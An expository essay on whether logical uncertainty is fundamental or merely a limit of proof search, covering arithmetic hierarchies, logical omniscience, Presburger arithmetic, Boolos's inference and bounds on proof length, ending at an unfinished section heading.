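# Is Logical Uncertainty Fundamental, or Only a Result of Limited Proof Search?

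## What it means to be uncertain about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a person already knows. For example, someone can know the definition of pi without knowing whether its googolth digit is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), or can see all of a computer program's code without knowing whether the program ever halts. Neither case involves chance or a missing fact about the physical world, because the definition of pi fixes every digit and the code fixes everything the program will do.

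For the digit, mathematicians know a calculation that gives the answer after finitely many steps, though nobody could carry it out. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) expresses the natural reaction as a probability of about one tenth for each possible digit. The halting question is harder. Running the program settles it if the program halts, but a program still going after a billion years might stop a minute later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method answers the question for all programs. For some programs, perhaps nothing settles it. People disagree about whether these two cases differ in kind or only in the amount of work they require, and understanding that disagreement requires being fairly exact about proof.

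### Formal systems and the simplest search

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms with rules for deriving new sentences. The definition requires that a mechanical procedure can tell whether any given sentence is an axiom and whether any given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check any candidate proof.

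Two axiom systems recur in this debate. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its core is a weaker system called Q, which has seven axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and the "successor" operation that leads from each number to the next. PA adds induction, the principle that every number has a property if 0 has it and the successor of any number with the property has it too. Induction supplies a separate axiom for each property the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still recognise each of them. The other system is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, or ZFC. Batzoglou (2021) points out in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem* that most axiom systems cover a single domain, such as geometry or group theory, whereas ZFC is meant to be a foundation for all of mathematics.

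Proofs are checkable strings of symbols, so they can be found by brute force. The search goes through all strings of one symbol, then all strings of two, then three, and checks whether each is a proof of the sentence in question. If a proof exists, the search reaches it after finitely many steps. This is impractical, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. Run without a target sentence, the same procedure lists every theorem of the system one by one.

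Being able to list the theorems of PA is not enough to determine whether any given sentence is a theorem, because a sentence that has not yet appeared may appear later or never. If a machine could also list all the non-theorems, a reasoner could determine whether any sentence is a theorem by waiting for it to appear on one of the two lists. But no machine can list all the non-theorems of PA.

A reasoner can search for a proof of a sentence and a proof of its negation at the same time. If the theory is complete, meaning that it always proves one or the other, this search always ends, so unlimited time would remove every doubt. The theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski showed that the standard first-order theories of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry are too. But if PA and ZFC are consistent, then by Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness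 theorem each has independent sentences, which it neither proves nor refutes, and the search never ends for those sentences.

### Truth and provability

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it is complete but useless. An arithmetical system meets the stronger condition of soundness if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers.

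Truth here depends on the numbers themselves, not on axioms. "2 + 2 = 4" is true because the two sides are equal. A claim about all natural numbers is true if it holds for each one, even if no finite argument covers every case. A claim is provable only if there is such an argument. Many people use "true" and "provable" interchangeably in ordinary mathematics without trouble, because nearly every claim they meet is both or neither, but this debate is mostly about the difference between them.

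A sound system is always consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. Suppose we add to PA the axiom "PA is inconsistent", written as a sentence about numbers that encode proofs. If PA is in fact consistent, the new axiom is false, but PA cannot disprove it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The enlarged system is then consistent even though it proves a falsehood, and no search for a contradiction will expose the error. Someone who treats proofs as a guide to truth is therefore relying on more than consistency.

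### What checking cases can settle

How far a search gets depends on the form of the sentence. Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by the pattern of "some" and "every" that comes before a computation guaranteed to finish.

A Σ₁ ("sigma-one") sentence is a claim that some number passes a mechanical check. "This program halts" has that form because a single number can encode the complete record of a run from start to halt, which can then be checked step by step. Trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm the claim if it is true, but will continue forever without refuting it if it is false.

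The situation is reversed for a Π₁ sentence ("pi-one"), which claims that every number passes a mechanical check. The usual example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A search will eventually find a counterexample if a Π₁ sentence is false, but will run forever without confirming the sentence if it is true. The two forms are negations of each other, so Goldbach's conjecture can be restated as a question about halting. A program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts at the first even number that is not a sum of two primes, runs forever exactly if the conjecture is true.

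A Π₂ sentence claims that for every number there is another that passes a mechanical check. The twin prime conjecture, that for every number n there is a prime p above n such that p + 2 is also prime, has this form. Checking cases can neither confirm nor refute such a sentence. Finding a twin pair above a million settles the cases up to a million but leaves infinitely many open, and a long stretch without pairs doesn't rule out a later one. A stronger conjecture can be refutable by checking cases. The claim that a twin pair always lies between n and 2ⁿ once n is above 2 is Π₁, because each case needs only a finite search, and a single failure would refute it.

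A problem list from a 2026 workshop co-sponsored by the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) includes Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture among problems generally viewed as out of reach of current methods. Both may still come within reach, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases in a few pages without checking them one by one. One example is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two positive integers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This follows from Goldbach's conjecture, because a prime has exactly one prime factor. Like Goldbach's conjecture, it is Π₁, so no amount of testing could have established it. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved it for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then proved it outright, with a proof checked in the formal language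 Lean, according to *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. The Riemann hypothesis itself, which has an equivalent Π₁ form and was long a stock example of an open question, was resolved on 20 November 2026, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

### Why PA proves every true Σ₁ sentence

Σ₁ is special among these forms because PA, and even the weak system Q, proves every true Σ₁ sentence.

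A small case contains the whole argument. Take the sentence "some number added to itself gives 4". It is true, and 2 is the number that makes it so. Write x′ for the successor of x, so that 2 is short for 0′′. The axioms of Q include two rules for addition: x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′. Applying the second rule twice and then the first gives

2 + 2 = (2 + 1)′ = (2 + 0)′′ = 2′′ = 4.

Each equation is a line in a formal proof, and "there is an x such that x + x = 4" follows from "2 + 2 = 4" by elementary logic.

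Other checks work the same way but need longer proofs. Multiplication has its own two rules. The proof that 3 and 5 differ uses Q's axioms that zero is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. If a check contains a phrase like "for every number below 1,000", the phrase becomes a thousand separate facts, each with its own short proof. So whenever a number passes a mechanical check, the calculation translates line by line into a proof, from which the claim that some number passes follows. If a program halts, PA proves that it halts, though the proof may be about as long as the run.

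Equivalently, Q refutes every false Π₁ sentence, because a false one has a counterexample that a finite calculation can verify. Suppose somebody showed that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA. Then PA would not refute it, so it would have no counterexample and would be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this reasoning to explain why Gödel's sentence is true if the system is consistent. The reasoning does not apply to the twin prime conjecture, which could be false without any finite calculation showing it. A proof that the conjecture is independent of PA would therefore not settle whether it is true.

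A proof of a Σ₁ sentence guarantees its truth only if the system proves no false Σ₁ sentences, a condition logicians call 1-consistency. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" does not meet this condition.

### Why probability theory has no room for the doubt

Standard probability theory cannot represent doubt about the digit of pi if the reasoner is certain of the axioms of PA. The theory spreads a total weight of 1 over possible outcomes, and the probability of a sentence is the weight of the outcomes in which it is true. Suppose a reasoner gives each axiom of PA probability 1. Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and the chance that at least one of them is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false, which is zero. The theorem is true in every outcome where those axioms are true, so it also has probability 1, however long its proof is.

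A reasoner who obeys the rules must therefore give probability 1 to the correct answer about whether the googolth digit is odd or even, without doing any calculation. This assumption is called logical omniscience. It also affects reasoning about evidence, because Bayesian reasoning compares hypotheses by how probable each makes the evidence. As LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* notes, working that out requires knowing what each hypothesis implies.

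Simply assigning probability 0.5 to "odd" leads to absurdity, according to an argument on LessWrong. One of the two parities is impossible, and in classical logic an impossible statement implies anything, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. A 50% chance of a billion dollars is worth $500 million, so the bettor should pay up to that sum for a bet on the digit. The mistake is to treat an impossibility as a scenario with consequences of its own. Standard theory avoids it by giving the impossible parity probability zero, which again assumes omniscience. A usable theory would have to let a reasoner consider the impossible parity for a while without drawing every conclusion from it.

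Uncertainty about mathematics is a practical problem for researchers who study idealised agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do with a given input. Emmy is part of the world she reasons about and smaller than it, so she cannot hold all of it in her mind and may not know how a given possible world would behave. Demski and Garrabrant list combining logic with probability among the open problems for agents like her. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked, had earlier described the same problem in *New report*, its announcement of a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein: someone may know a programming language and a program written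 in it, and still not know what the program outputs.

Even a logically omniscient reasoner, who gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to everything PA refutes, can still be uncertain about sentences independent of PA. The axioms are compatible with such a sentence and with its negation, so the reasoner can give both a positive probability. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore arise because the reasoner has not finished working out the consequences of the axioms, or because the axioms leave the sentence open. More computing helps only with the first kind of uncertainty.

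### Three senses of "unprovable"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "unprovable", which people use for at least three situations.

A sentence is practically unprovable if it has a proof in the system but none that the reasoner could find or write down with the resources available. As far as anyone knows, the parity of the googolth digit is practically unprovable. PA proves the right answer, but writing out the known calculation would take something like a googol steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

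A sentence is unprovable in a system if no proof of any length exists from that system's axioms. This is the sense used in Gödel's theorems, and it is always relative to a particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misunderstanding to read the first theorem as showing that some truths cannot be proved at all. Any sentence that is unprovable in one system can be proved trivially in another that takes it as an axiom, though we learn nothing from such a proof. But some arithmetical truths are unprovable even in ZFC, and proving them would require methods beyond those mathematicians now accept as unproblematic.

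In the strongest sense, a sentence is absolutely unprovable if it has no proof from any axioms that an idealised mathematician could come to justify. Without the requirement that the axioms be justifiable, every sentence would count as provable, since it could itself be taken as an axiom. Whether any sentence is absolutely unprovable remains in dispute.

A reasoner with unlimited time could search through all strings and eventually find a proof of any statement provable in the system. This would eliminate practical unprovability but leave unprovability in the system unchanged. The question is whether what remains is still uncertainty about mathematics, and whether it is permanent.

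Some people think all logical uncertainty is like uncertainty about an uncomputed digit of pi, which more computing power would resolve. Others argue from Gödel's theorems that a proof search in any fixed system will miss some truths, so some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited time. More optimistic people accept that each system has gaps but expect mathematicians to keep finding justified new axioms, so that no sentence stays permanently undecided. Some philosophers doubt that every independent sentence has a truth value, and if one has none, there may be nothing for a probability to be about. Some people who are mainly interested in agents would limit the subject to resolvable sentences, those known in advance to have a proof or a refutation, because they think no others affect what an agent should do.

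## The view that only computing power is missing

The simplest answer is that logical uncertainty is only a shortage of computing power. For example, someone who assigns a 50% probability to the googolth digit of pi being odd already has the definition of pi and a method for calculating the digit, so no axiom is missing and no experiment would help. A fast enough computer would change the 50% to 0% or 100%, so "only expenditure of finite computational power stands between the uncertainty and 100% certainty" (LessWrong).

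LessWrong compares the digit of pi to a coin that has already landed heads. The air currents and the thrower's muscles made heads inevitable, yet a probability of one half for tails was reasonable. But it is much easier to picture the coin landing tails than to picture a world where pi has a different digit. A defender of the computing view can reply that the probability described how much the bettor had managed to find out, not the coin or the digit.

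It is less obvious why the probability should be one half. Yuan noted in 2016 that nobody had proved that pi is normal. In a normal number, all digits, and all blocks of digits of the same length, appear equally often in the long run. Even a proof of normality would not determine the googolth digit, since changing one digit of a normal number leaves it normal. Better support comes from the trillions of digits of pi that computers have calculated, about half of which are odd. Someone who bets at even odds on whether computed digits they haven't seen are odd will roughly break even.

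### Pricing a bet on the digit

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the googolth digit is odd. Fifty cents seems a fair price, but the billion-dollar argument on LessWrong gives a price as high as $500 million. One parity is impossible, and an impossible statement implies anything, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. The argument multiplies that win by the one-half probability assigned to the impossible parity. But the impossible parity also implies that the bettor loses a billion dollars, so the argument can support any price, and the error must come before the multiplication.

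The bettor gives 50% to "the digit is odd" and 50% to "the digit is even". The error is to then rename one of these "the parity that the digit does not have" and keep the 50%. The digit cannot have a parity that it does not have, so that outcome should get probability zero without any calculation. This also removes the half a billion dollars that depended on the 50%.

Suppose the bettor sticks to "odd" and "even". If the digit is even, "the digit is odd" does imply everything. But to derive the billion dollars from it, the bettor would first have to prove that the digit is even, and nobody can carry out that calculation. If someone did, the probability of "odd" would drop to zero. So the bettor never has both a positive probability for "odd" and a derivation of a billion dollars from it. The ticket is worth 50 cents until the answer is known, and then $1 or nothing.

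### Probabilities that change with thinking

This answer conflicts with standard probability theory, which gives the correct parity a probability of 1 from the start. The British statistician I. J. Good accepted the conflict and argued that a probability can change through thinking alone. In chess, for example, a player can see every piece, and the rules fix the result of perfect play, but the player's estimate of the chances still changes as they look further ahead.

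The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a person is irrational if their betting odds would let somebody sell them a set of bets that loses money in every possible situation. Anyone who bets against a theorem seems to be in this position. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that "possible" should mean possible as far as the person knows. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit cannot rule out either parity, so both count as possible, and even odds no longer guarantee a loss.

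The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, developed this idea in 1983 and showed why it matters for science as well as for mathematics. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Call the theory T and the evidence e. If e is already certain, then P(e) = 1, and P(e | T), the probability of e given T, is also 1. Bayes's rule then gives

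P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T).

So old evidence could never support a new theory, which is absurd. Garber proposed that Einstein gained confidence in his theory by discovering that it implied the orbit. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he wrote the theory down. Garber also saw no reason to treat ignorance of logic as worse than other ignorance. He thought that not knowing the least prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

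Garber did not think that Good's changing probabilities solved the problem. A person who learns that T implies e would have to set P(e | T) to 1 and then repair their other probabilities. This leaves open whether P(T) should rise, fall or stay the same. The problem is worse with old evidence, because P(e | T) is already 1 and learning the implication changes nothing.

His own solution was to work only with the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, and to treat "T implies e" as a single unanalysed sentence, like "it is raining". The possible situations are then all the ways of marking these sentences true or false. "T implies e" is false in some of them, so a person can doubt it without facing a certain loss. Garber added one rule to make such sentences behave like implications: anyone certain of A and of "A implies B" must be certain of B. He then proved that a person can obey this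 rule and still give nearly every implication a probability strictly between 0 and 1. (The exceptions are implications from a logical truth to a contradiction, which get 0.)

Garber's method also blocks the billion-dollar argument, because no rule leads from "the digit is odd" to "the bettor wins a billion dollars" if the two are unanalysed sentences. However, the method gives the computing view no advantage over its rivals, because it works whether or not a sentence has a proof. A person could use it to doubt an independent sentence in the same way as a digit of pi. Garber showed that a rational person can have such doubts, but not that more computing would remove them.

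In a 2015 MIRI report, Soares and Fallenstein include a shortage of computing power in their description of logical uncertainty. They imagine a box with one chute where a ball goes in, two chutes where it might come out, and a complex machine in between. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty about the world. A logically uncertain person may know which machine it is and understand every part of it, but lack the computing power to work out which chute the ball will come out of.

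When discussing the report, Soares also gave the example of a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than a googol symbols long and then prints whether it found one. One of the two outputs was logically impossible, but at the time nobody knew which.

Both of these processes are certain to end, because the ball always comes out and there are only finitely many strings shorter than a googol symbols. If the ball might instead go round inside the box forever, watching it would be like running a program that may never halt. The original example gives no reason to think that more computing power would settle whether the ball ever comes out.

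### Hilbert's conviction

The mathematician David Hilbert made a much broader claim in *Mathematical Problems*, a lecture he gave in Paris in 1900. He was convinced that every definite mathematical problem can be settled exactly, either by an answer or by a proof that no solution is possible. "In mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*", he said, using the Latin for "we shall not know". Smith, in *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, traces the slogan *ignorabimus* to an 1872 speech by the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who thought that scientists would never understand certain things, such as the nature of matter and force.

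Hilbert's examples were harder than computing a digit of pi. They included whether there are infinitely many primes of the form 2ⁿ + 1 and whether the Euler–Mascheroni constant, a number close to 0.577, is irrational. Both claims are Π₂. The first is true exactly when, for every number, there is a larger prime of that form. The second is true exactly when, for every fraction, computing the constant to enough decimal places shows that the two differ. Checking cases can't settle either claim, however fast the computer. Hilbert was confident because he expected mathematicians to find proofs.

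Hilbert admitted that nobody had proved this conviction. He supported it with the history of problems such as squaring the circle, where centuries of failure ended in a proof that the construction is impossible. That proof answers the original question, but a proof that the twin prime conjecture is independent of PA would leave open whether the conjecture is true, and it is not clear that Hilbert would have counted such a proof as a settlement.

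*The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), a historical article from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, calls Hilbert's conviction that every mathematical problem can be solved the "axiom of solvability". Hilbert hoped that a consistency proof would remove doubts about the real numbers, but he took solvability as an assumption. He was still defending it in September 1930, when he said in a speech in Königsberg, "We must know, we will know." Smith notes that Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city the day before.

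### A theory where computing is all that is missing

Hilbert's optimism was right for one part of arithmetic. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an algorithm to decide whether any given sentence follows from given axioms. According to Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, Tarski then asked a student, Mojżesz Presburger, to investigate a fragment of number theory that has addition but no multiplication. Presburger proved it complete within a couple of months, in his master's thesis. Logicians now call this fragment Presburger arithmetic. It can express claims about sums, order and equality, with "every" and "some" in any combination. It can also express multiplication by a fixed number, because 3y is y + y + y.

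Presburger's method removes the words "some" and "every" from a claim one at a time until only simple checks are left. One such claim is that coins worth 3 and 5 can make every whole amount above 7. In symbols, for every whole number x above 7 there are some coin counts y and z such that x = 3y + 5z. Checking x = 8, 9, 10 and so on would never end.

The number of 5s, z, can go first. Three 5s are worth the same as five 3s, so the shopper never needs more than two 5s. The claim becomes that x equals 3y, 3y + 5 or 3y + 10 for some y. The number of 3s, y, can go next, because "x = 3y for some y" just means that 3 divides x. So x has to meet one of three conditions:

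- 3 divides x
- x is at least 5, and 3 divides x − 5
- x is at least 10, and 3 divides x − 10

Every whole number above 7 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. The remainder is 0 for 9, 12, 15 and so on, 1 for 10, 13, 16 and so on, and 2 for 8, 11, 14 and so on. The claim is therefore true, and three checks cover infinitely many cases.

The general procedure works similarly. If some number satisfies a set of inequalities and divisibility conditions, one can be found within a fixed distance of one of the bounds, or among finitely many small values if there are no bounds. The procedure can therefore replace "some number" with a finite list of alternatives. The formula may grow enormously, but the procedure always ends with "true" or "false".

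Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that every decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic, however clever, needs an enormous number of steps in the worst case. According to the abstract of a 1998 reprint, there is a constant c above zero such that, for every decision procedure and every sufficiently large n, some sentence of length n takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps. If c were one tenth and 100 symbols were long enough for the bound to apply, some sentence of 100 symbols would need more than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸, and some sentence of 110 symbols would need more than the square of that number.

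Looking for short proofs instead doesn't help, because the same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs in any complete set of axioms that a computer can easily recognise. Some sentences of Presburger arithmetic are therefore practically unprovable for any reasoner that could exist, although each has a proof or a refutation. Most sentences that people care about are much easier. Haase points out that the very hard ones need long alternations of "every" and "some", which rarely come up in applications. An algorithm from the 1970s decides every Presburger sentence in triply exponential time, one exponential more than Fischer and Rabin's bound. No computable limit of this kind exists for systems as strong as PA.

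All uncertainty about what follows from Presburger's axioms therefore comes from limited computing power. A reasoner with unlimited time would give every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, and would know in advance roughly the longest a calculation could take.

### Sentences with a known procedure

Presburger arithmetic is complete only because its language can express so little. Without multiplication, it cannot define prime numbers, so it cannot state Goldbach's conjecture. PA can state it, but PA is incomplete if it is consistent. The computing view therefore needs a way to identify the sentences of PA that, like a claim about a digit of pi, enough computation would settle.

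The mathematician Alex Mennen has suggested keeping the term "logical uncertainty" for cases where someone knows a procedure that would give the answer but lacks the resources to run it. His examples include whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes, and the first digit of Graham's number, which is far too large to write out. He knew of no such procedure for the twin prime conjecture, and he calls doubt about it "mathematical uncertainty". Someone who is logically uncertain knows that either a proof or a refutation exists and wonders which, while someone who is mathematically uncertain wonders what is true, and there may be no proof either way. Mennen thinks that only logical uncertainty matters in practice.

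Σ₁ sentences fall between the two. If "this program halts" is true, PA proves it, so doubting it is much like wondering whether a proof exists. If it is false, PA may be unable to refute it. Mennen leaves these sentences out of logical uncertainty unless they are already known to be resolvable.

Mennen's distinction depends on what people know, so a sentence can move from one category to the other. Presburger's thesis moved every sentence about addition at once. A sentence that counts as mathematically uncertain today may have a proof that nobody has found, in which case more computing would settle it. Mennen's second category therefore includes more than the independent sentences.

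The computing view is correct for resolvable sentences. Each has a proof or a refutation, and a search through all strings will reach it, so enough computing removes the doubt as long as the system proves nothing false. The same search will find any proof of any other sentence, but there may be none to find. We know that a proof or refutation exists for the digit of pi because the calculation always finishes, and for sentences about addition because Presburger proved it. Nobody has shown this for the twin prime conjecture, so anyone who says that enough computing would settle it is assuming that a proof or refutation exists. People who think that some uncertainty is permanent deny this assumption for at least some sentences. A longer search will settle the disagreement about a sentence only if it finds a proof or refutation, because an unfinished search doesn't show whether one exists.

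## How long proofs can be, and why a search cannot know when to stop

A search that goes through all strings in order of length will eventually find any proof that exists, but even a short proof can take too long to find in practice. In a formal language with 20 symbols, a proof of 1,000 symbols would fill less than half a page, but there are 20¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰¹, strings of that length. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far. Even if each operation could check an entire string, the search would by now have covered only strings of up to 92 symbols.

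This count applies only to blind search, which neither mathematicians nor AI systems use to look for proofs. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models in November 2026 has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A blind search would not have found it. The number of candidate strings is therefore a poor guide to which proofs people can find. Proof length is a stricter limit, because no searcher, however clever, can write down a proof that is too long to fit in the universe.

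### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published a valid argument from five short axioms that nobody could ever write out in full in ordinary logic. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, state it with abstract symbols, but it is easier to follow with numbers. Three of the axioms describe a function f:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
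- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))

The other two are that the number 1 has some property D, and that if x has D then so does x + 1. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

This looks obvious, since if D holds for a number, it holds for the next. The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). The axioms make f(1, y) equal to 2y and f(2, y) equal to 2^y. f(3, y) is a tower of y twos, so f(3, 4) is 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger still.

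PA uses first-order logic, in which one can make statements about every number but not about every property of numbers. A first-order prover with only these five axioms can show that 2 has D, then 3, then 4, and so on. Boolos showed that a proof without lemmas needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5).

Lemmas don't shorten the proof enough. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the lemma one would want is about properties in general, so first-order logic cannot express it. Other lemmas would not be enough either. By a general theorem, removing every lemma from a first-order proof lengthens it at most to roughly a tower of twos as high as the original proof is long. Since f(5, 5) is a tower of twos whose height is far greater than f(4, 4), even a proof with lemmas would have to be longer than f(4, 4).

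Second-order logic allows statements about all properties, and the proof in it is short. We call a property inductive if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. We call a number reachable if it has every inductive property. Then 1 is reachable, and x + 1 is reachable whenever x is, so 5 is reachable. We say that y has the property Rₓ if f(x, y) is reachable.

R₁ is inductive, because f(1, 1) = 2 is reachable and adding 2 to a reachable number gives another reachable number. The main step is to show that if Rₓ is inductive, so is Rₓ₊₁. The number 1 has Rₓ₊₁ because f(x + 1, 1) = 2. Suppose y has Rₓ₊₁, so that f(x + 1, y) is reachable. A reachable number has every inductive property, including Rₓ, so f(x, f(x + 1, y)) is reachable. By the third axiom this number is f(x + 1, y + 1), so y + 1 also has Rₓ₊₁.

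Repeating the main step four times shows that R₅ is inductive. Since 5 is reachable, it has R₅, which means that f(5, 5) is reachable. Therefore f(5, 5) has every inductive property, including D.

Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to automated theorem provers that can reason about properties. The provers failed on the problem as Boolos stated it because they lacked a good definition. When the researchers supplied definitions of "inductive" and of a property like Rₓ, several provers found the lemmas and the proof by themselves. In a version with a single definition, the prover E needed only a few milliseconds. By contrast, a first-order prover limited to the five axioms would fail on any computer that could exist.

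### Showing that there is no short contradiction

PA has induction among its axioms, so it would have a short proof of Boolos's example, but it also has very long proofs. For each number n, let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in PA of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction". Only finitely many strings are that short, so if PA is consistent, it can prove Con(n) by checking them all. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, that proof of Con(1,000) would have to check about 10¹³⁰¹ strings.

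Pavel Pudlák found a much shorter proof, which he describes in a later survey, *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, though not for all of its sentences at once. A proof of n symbols can only contain sentences up to a certain complexity, so PA can show that every line of such a proof is true, and therefore that no line is a contradiction. The length of this argument grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The method also works for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory.

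Harvey Friedman had already proved in 1979 that, for some ε > 0, every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, so the proofs cannot be very short either. His argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof of n symbols or fewer". If the sentence had such a proof, PA could verify this by calculation, and so would prove both the sentence and its negation. So if PA is consistent, the sentence is true, and PA can prove it by checking all the short strings, but only with a proof of more than n symbols. PA can also derive the sentence quickly from Con(m), where m is at most a fixed power of n. A very short proof of Con(m) would therefore give a proof of the sentence with n symbols or fewer, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

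*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) notes that the length of Con(n) grows only with the number of digits in n, so a lower bound of n^ε means that the proof grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. A googol, for example, has only 101 digits. Pudlák gives a sharper lower bound, proportional to n/(log n)², for proofs that can introduce a name for an object once they have shown that it exists. If the constant factor is close to 1, any such proof of Con(googol) has at least about 10⁹⁵ symbols, whereas Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits.

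With "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom, Con(googol) follows almost at once. This short proof is not available in PA itself, because PA, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency. (Friedman's bound implies this too, since otherwise every Con(n) would have a PA proof not much longer than the sentence Con(n).) Con(googol) is a resolvable sentence, and enough computing would settle it, but anyone who already believes that PA is consistent can settle it without computing.

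A proof of Con(n) could also help someone decide whether to start a search. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary sceptic, Ulphia, who thinks that only claims about manageable finite numbers have meaning and wonders whether to look for a contradiction in PA. If a weaker system she trusts proved Con(n) for some very large n, she could decide not to look. But Pudlák and others suspect that the length of the shortest proof of Con(n) in a weaker system grows faster than any power of n. If so, any proof Ulphia could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

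If PA remains consistent when the axiom "PA is consistent" is added, then PA can prove, for each n, that the enlarged system has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes proofs of these statements that use a brute-force check and have exponential length. The conjecture is that no proofs exist whose length is bounded by a fixed power of n. Nobody has proved this conjecture, and Pudlák expects proving it to be extremely difficult, because a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem.

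### Why no formula gives a stopping point

A searcher can calculate in advance how long a proof of Con(n) might be, but no such calculation works for the theorems of PA in general.

Suppose there were a computable function B such that every PA theorem of k symbols had a proof of at most B(k) symbols. One could then find out whether PA proves a sentence of k symbols by computing B(k) and checking every string up to that length. If none of them was a proof of the sentence, PA would not prove it. This procedure always ends, so it would decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

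It would then also decide which programs halt, because PA proves "this program halts" for every program that does halt and, assuming that it proves no false Σ₁ sentences, for no others. Turing's result rules out any such method, so B cannot exist. (A longer argument reaches the same conclusion if PA is merely consistent.)

B could be any computable function, however fast it grows. Boolos's f, for example, is computable, so for infinitely many k, some theorem of k symbols has no proof with fewer than f(k, k) symbols.

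For each k, there is a limit to how long a proof PA needs for any theorem of k symbols, even though no formula gives it. PA has only finitely many theorems of k symbols, each with a shortest proof, and L(k) is the length of the longest of these shortest proofs. Anyone who knew L(1,000), or any larger number, could determine which 1,000-symbol sentences PA proves by searching all proofs up to that length, which is a finite task. A searcher who passes L(1,000) without realizing it has already found a proof of every 1,000-symbol theorem, but will keep looking for proofs of the remaining sentences, which have none.

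PA cannot establish a stopping point even for the sentence "0 = 1". Suppose PA proved that if "0 = 1" has a proof, it has one of at most N symbols. If PA is consistent, it could then verify that no string up to that length is a proof of "0 = 1", and conclude that no proof exists. PA would then have proved its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. ZFC does prove that PA is consistent, so someone who trusts ZFC can stop looking for a proof of "0 = 1" in PA. But ZFC has no computable limit on the length of its own proofs either, and it cannot give a stopping point for every sentence of PA.

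A searcher who has found nothing therefore cannot in general tell whether a proof is still far off or doesn't exist. But a procedure with a known time limit can decide any sentence about addition alone, and mathematicians have proved some other sentences independent of PA, so a searcher can stop looking for proofs of those in PA. No trustworthy formal system can prove independence for every sentence that is independent of PA. If one could, searching for a proof, a refutation and an independence proof at the same time would always turn up one of the three, and this would decide which sentences are theorems, which no procedure can do. So whichever system a searcher uses, there will be some independent sentences for which it cannot show that the search is hopeless.

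### How much a new axiom can shorten a proof

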